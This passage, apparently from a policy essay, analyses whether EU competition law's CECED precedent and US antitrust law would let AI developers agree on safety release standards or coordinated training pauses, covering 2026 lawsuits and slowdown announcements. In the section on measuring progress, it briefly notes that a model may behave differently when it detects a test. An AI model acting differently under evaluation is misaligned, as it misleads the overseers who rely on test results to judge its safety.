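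For the Assist Clause, Hua and Belfield use an example from the Commission's 2011 guidelines in which two engineering companies jointly develop a car component that reduces fuel consumption. The Commission thought the savings to consumers would probably outweigh the restriction of competition.

In both cases, companies worked together to develop a better product, which is not much like agreeing to withhold products. CECED would have been a closer precedent, especially where Hua and Belfield say that a restriction by object can qualify for exemption in theory but rarely does in practice. But it would not have solved their problem with evidence, because the Commission could calculate what a buyer would save on electricity, whereas AI companies would have to estimate how much an agreement reduced the chance of an accident or attack.

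Hua and Belfield also cite the Consumer Detergents decision of April 2011 as a warning. Procter & Gamble, Unilever and Henkel had joined a trade-association initiative to reduce the environmental impact of laundry detergents, and they coordinated prices while carrying it out. The Commission fined Procter & Gamble 211.2 million euros and Unilever 104 million. Henkel escaped a fine because it had reported the cartel. The initiative brought the companies together, though its environmental aim didn't require them to coordinate prices. AI companies that meet to discuss safety would face the same temptation to coordinate prices.

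It is unclear who first applied CECED to AI. CSER's short description of Belfield's 2022 talk on the 2021 article doesn't mention the decision either. Anyone who uses CECED to defend an AI safety agreement therefore needs to justify the comparison without relying on the article.

### What they conclude

Hua and Belfield conclude that EU competition law "should not be an insurmountable obstacle" to cooperation that legitimately makes AI safer. This conclusion depends on companies changing their plans to reduce the legal risk, so it is weaker than a claim that such cooperation is generally lawful. Some changes make little difference to the plan, such as replacing a competitor with an independent auditor, but others weaken it. Hua and Belfield admit that leaving enough competition to satisfy the law runs against the main purpose of the Assist Clause. They recommend that companies seek specialist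 legal advice if they want to carry out the clause late in development, when the loss of competition could be greatest.

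## How far the reasoning fits an AI safety agreement

Whether the CECED reasoning carries over to AI depends on what the developers agree to do. The leading developers might agree not to release any model that fails a published safety test run by an independent body. This "release standard" is about as close to the washing-machine ban as an AI agreement could get. They might instead agree to stop training more capable models for six months. This "coordinated pause" might do more to slow a race, but it is much harder to defend.

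Like the washing-machine ban, the release standard sets a minimum and lets each developer decide how to meet it. Developers outside the agreement can release whatever they like. The independent body also keeps rivals from seeing one another's unreleased models, much as CECED's notary kept manufacturers from seeing one another's sales.

Both agreements would probably still fall under Article 101(1). Developers who adopted the release standard would jointly give up a choice each had made for itself, as the washing-machine makers did, and a pause would directly limit technical development. The developers would therefore have to prove that their agreement met all four conditions of Article 101(3).

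### Progress without an energy label

Washing-machine makers could measure their progress on a scale that the EU had already made compulsory. AI models have no comparable official scale for safety. Someone would have to decide which dangers to test for and what counts as a fail, and experts disagree about both. A model may also behave differently when it detects a test, so a pass is less informative than a measurement of a washing machine's electricity use.

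The choice of test also matters for competition. CECED's members could choose only which energy classes to drop, whereas AI developers who wrote their own test could set a pass mark that a rival would not meet.

The developers could give some evidence of what the release standard changed, for example by counting how many previously released models would have failed it. They would find it much harder to show how many accidents those models would have caused.

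Another difference is that every washing-machine manufacturer knew how to reach class C, whereas a developer whose model fails a safety test may not know how to fix it. If no leading developer could get a new model to pass the test, the release standard would in effect pause their releases.

A coordinated pause doesn't improve any product by itself. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) presents its benefit as time for safety research and regulation to catch up with what AI can do. The developers would have to show that this work would happen during the six months and make AI safer. Alaga and Schuett's version is easier to defend on this point, because developers would use the pause to investigate a particular danger and add safeguards.

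### What users would lose and gain

Buyers of efficient washing machines got their money back through lower bills. Users of AI would give up something fairly certain, earlier access to a better model, in return for a lower chance of an accident.

The developers would have to prove that the agreement lowers the chance of an accident enough to justify its cost to users. Suppose, using invented figures, that an agreement delays a model, that the delay costs users 1 billion euros, and that the accident it might prevent would do 100 billion euros of harm. The agreement breaks even if it lowers the chance of the accident by 1 percentage point, for example from 4% to 3%, because 1% of 100 billion euros is 1 billion euros.

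This estimate includes the harm to everyone. Under the 2023 guidelines, the developers could count only the part that consumers in the relevant market would have suffered. If that part is 40%, the expected benefit falls to *p* × 40 billion euros, and the agreement breaks even only when *p* reaches 2.5 percentage points.

Developers outside the agreement make the test harder to pass. Suppose the chance of an accident is 4% and outsiders account for half of it. Even if the agreement made its members perfectly safe, it would lower the chance by only 2 percentage points. That reduction is enough to pass the test if all the harm counts, but not if only 40% of it does.

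The calculation is easy, but nobody can measure *p* with any confidence. CECED's estimate of the total environmental benefit was uncertain too, but the payback on a single machine did not depend on it. The nearest equivalent for AI would be a test that also caught everyday faults, such as leaking private data. Fewer such faults would benefit users directly, and companies could measure the improvement.

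A pause would probably harm users more than a release standard would, because it would delay safe models as well as dangerous ones. Felstead cites METR, an AI evaluation institute, which found that the length of the software tasks AI can complete on its own doubles roughly every four months. If a six-month pause set progress back by the full six months, AI systems at the end of it could handle tasks only about a third as long as they could have without it.

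### Whether something milder would do

The Commission's argument against relying on information campaigns applies well to AI safety. Publishing safety scores for AI models might not be enough, because a customer may well prefer a cheaper or more capable model if most of the danger falls on other people.

Existing law is a bigger obstacle. As Felstead points out, the EU's AI Act already requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate those models and reduce the risks. The release standard would have to go substantially further than the Act to be indispensable.

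To defend a pause, the developers would also have to explain why the release standard, which is less restrictive because it holds back only the models that fail, isn't enough. They could say that a model might do harm during training, before anyone tests it for release, or that no test is reliable enough. The lack of a reliable test may be a good reason for caution, but it would also make it harder to prove how much the pause improved safety.

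### Competition during and after the agreement

Like the washing-machine makers, AI developers under a release standard would still have plenty to compete on, such as price, speed and ability, as long as most models passed and every developer had fair access to the test.

A six-month pause would suspend competition over the next generation of models, which is probably the most important competition between leading developers. They could still compete on price and on products built with existing models. The Commission can accept a temporary loss of competition that has no lasting effect, but six months is a long time in such a fast-moving field, and companies outside the agreement could use that time to overtake the members.

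This is the catch-22 that Hua and Belfield described, and it is worse for AI than for washing machines. An outsider that sold class E machines added a little pollution and left most of the agreement's benefit intact, but one that trained a dangerous model could cause the accident the agreement was meant to prevent.

### The case for extending CECED

The two problems still have a similar structure. In both, much of the harm falls on people who did not buy the product, and customers have little reason to pay more to protect them.

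The case for cooperation is in one respect stronger for AI than for washing machines. Some washing-machine manufacturers already concentrated on the efficient classes before the agreement, so a company could evidently do that without an agreement and stay in business. An AI developer that pauses alone may lose its lead to a less careful rival. Felstead recalls that in 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with existential risk, called on all developers to pause large training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed its letter, but no developer paused. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that in July 2026 senior employees of several leading developers signed a statement that acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow".

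This helps explain why developers might need an agreement, but it doesn't prove that one would reduce accidents. The EU's top antitrust enforcer seems to think competition itself makes AI less risky, judging by the headline of Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*.

Companies can also use safety as a cover for collusion. One of the unnamed antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Bounds of Safety Cooperation* (2026) mentions a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Companies can collude even when their cooperation has a genuine public purpose, as they did in the Consumer Detergents cartel. An independent testing body would reduce this danger, but it couldn't prevent the companies from talking about other things.

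Another expert consulted by the Chamber would rather have the government regulate AI developers in advance. This is a strong policy objection, since a law would also bind companies that refuse to sign an agreement, and the washing-machine makers eventually asked for one. It is a weaker argument under Article 101(3), because companies can't pass laws and the Commission did not require CECED's members to wait for one.

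### Why the decision carries little weight in US law

Most of the leading AI developers are American, and US courts have no reason to follow a decision of the European Commission. US law also has no equivalent of Article 101(3). Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm to it. But they treat some, including most agreements between competitors to limit output, as illegal "per se", without considering any justification.

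Felstead thinks a formal pause agreement would risk this treatment. The features that would make it effective, such as firm commitments, verification and consequences for cheating, would also help a plaintiff prove that an unlawful agreement existed.

Even under the rule of reason, a court might refuse to consider safety. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by members, arguing that low bids would lead to poor work and endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had decided in favour of competition, so judges could not ask whether competition was good or bad for a particular industry. O'Keefe (2021), in *Antitrust-compliant AI industry self-regulation*, notes that the engineers' argument closely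 resembles the argument that an AI race leads companies to neglect safety.

O'Keefe still thinks antitrust law might allow something like a release standard. In *Allied Tube* (1988), the Supreme Court recognised that agreeing on a product standard implicitly involves agreeing not to make certain products. But it added that private safety standards can help competition if they rest on objective expert judgement and the procedure keeps companies with an interest in the outcome from biasing it. In a case about dentists' advertising, the Court also applied the rule of reason to a professional code that might correct a market failure. O'Keefe suggests that a professional body could similarly forbid AI engineers to build unsafe systems, because engineers know much more than their customers about whether a system is safe.

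O'Keefe claims only that a court might examine such a rule under the rule of reason, not that the court would uphold it. The benefit would also have to go to customers. Protecting the public at large would not count, so American developers could not use the most distinctive part of the CECED decision, which counted cleaner air for everyone as a benefit.

### The 2026 inquiry into collaboration

American companies also lack official guidance on working with competitors. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforce federal antitrust law, withdrew their guidelines on the subject in December 2024 (Felstead, *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, 2026). On 23 February 2026 the agencies opened a public inquiry into possible new guidance (Arnold & Porter, *Antitrust Agency Insights*, 2026).

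Several submissions asked the agencies to protect AI developers' joint safety work. The Mercatus Center, a research centre that generally favours free markets, wanted the agencies to presume that a genuine AI research venture helps competition if the companies limit it to activities such as research, testing and validation. That presumption could protect joint safety tests, but not an agreement to withhold models that fail.

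New guidance could not change the Sherman Act, so Felstead also suggests amending the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which protects joint research. Under that Act, courts judge qualifying ventures by the rule of reason, and successful plaintiffs can recover only their actual losses, not three times that amount. The Act excludes agreements that restrict output. Felstead would include them, for a limited time and subject to review, if they demonstrably reduced a specific risk.

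Some senators tried to add an antitrust exemption for AI to the annual defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). Most of the experts the Chamber of Commerce consulted opposed an exemption, though many wanted guidance. One warned that the ruling in *Professional Engineers* might prevent the antitrust agencies from weighing safety against lost competition at all.

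### From joint testing to a lawsuit

In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's models, a fairly safe form of cooperation under competition law. They did this by agreement, but Felstead describes no promise to withhold or delay anything, and the companies tested only models that were already public. Testing unreleased models might reveal more dangers in time to fix them, but it would also show each company what its rival was about to sell.

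In September 2026 the discussion moved to slowing development. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for the industry to slow down together and asking the US government for a "narrow waiver" for some safety conversations. The heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day, according to the Associated Press article *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). OpenAI's Sam Altman then said the company did not need to wait for an exemption. A day later, OpenAI's policy chief confirmed that OpenAI had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks, as Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*.

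In *Buist v. Anthropic*, filed on 18 September, four subscribers to the companies' AI services allege that the companies agreed to improve their products more slowly than competition would have required, and that this made subscriptions less valuable. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew the legal risk. Stan notes that they rely almost entirely on public statements and do not allege that the safety concerns are fake. Huamani reports that they also do not object to a company slowing down on its own.

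The public statements show that the companies' leaders liked the idea of a slowdown, but they are weaker evidence that any company promised to delay a particular model. Still, the case shows the danger of discussing a slowdown in public before the legal position is settled. EU law carries a similar risk, because the Commission has treated public announcements as a possible means of coordination.

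American officials have mostly been skeptical. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, giving a personal opinion, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for both regulation and an antitrust exemption (Godoy 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). He worried that regulation would keep new competitors out while the exemption let existing ones cooperate. The Trump administration dismissed the AI companies' request for an exemption as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Law360 also reports that another senior US official was more open, saying that enforcers needed to hear more about possible safety collaborations before deciding whether they were a problem.

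### The announcements of 30 November 2026

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. If Anthropic decided this alone and would do it whatever its rivals did, there is no agreement and the company needs no exemption. A conditional promise would be riskier. Felstead recounts that earlier in the year, Anthropic wrote that it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did so too. If rivals accepted an offer like that, they and Anthropic could be making an unlawful agreement.

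On the same day, Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). Developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. This is only a proposal, but if other companies accepted it, they would be agreeing to restrict what their models can do, as in a pause, except that a developer with adequate safeguards could continue.

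OpenAI suggested measuring perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. The energy classes in the CECED agreement measured electricity use, which was the source of the harm. Perplexity measures ability rather than danger, so a limit based on it would be a bit like restricting how well a machine washes instead of how much electricity it uses. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, with the company's own figures and an offer to collaborate, but also argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. Developers would struggle to prove that a limit was indispensable while they still disagreed about what it should measure.
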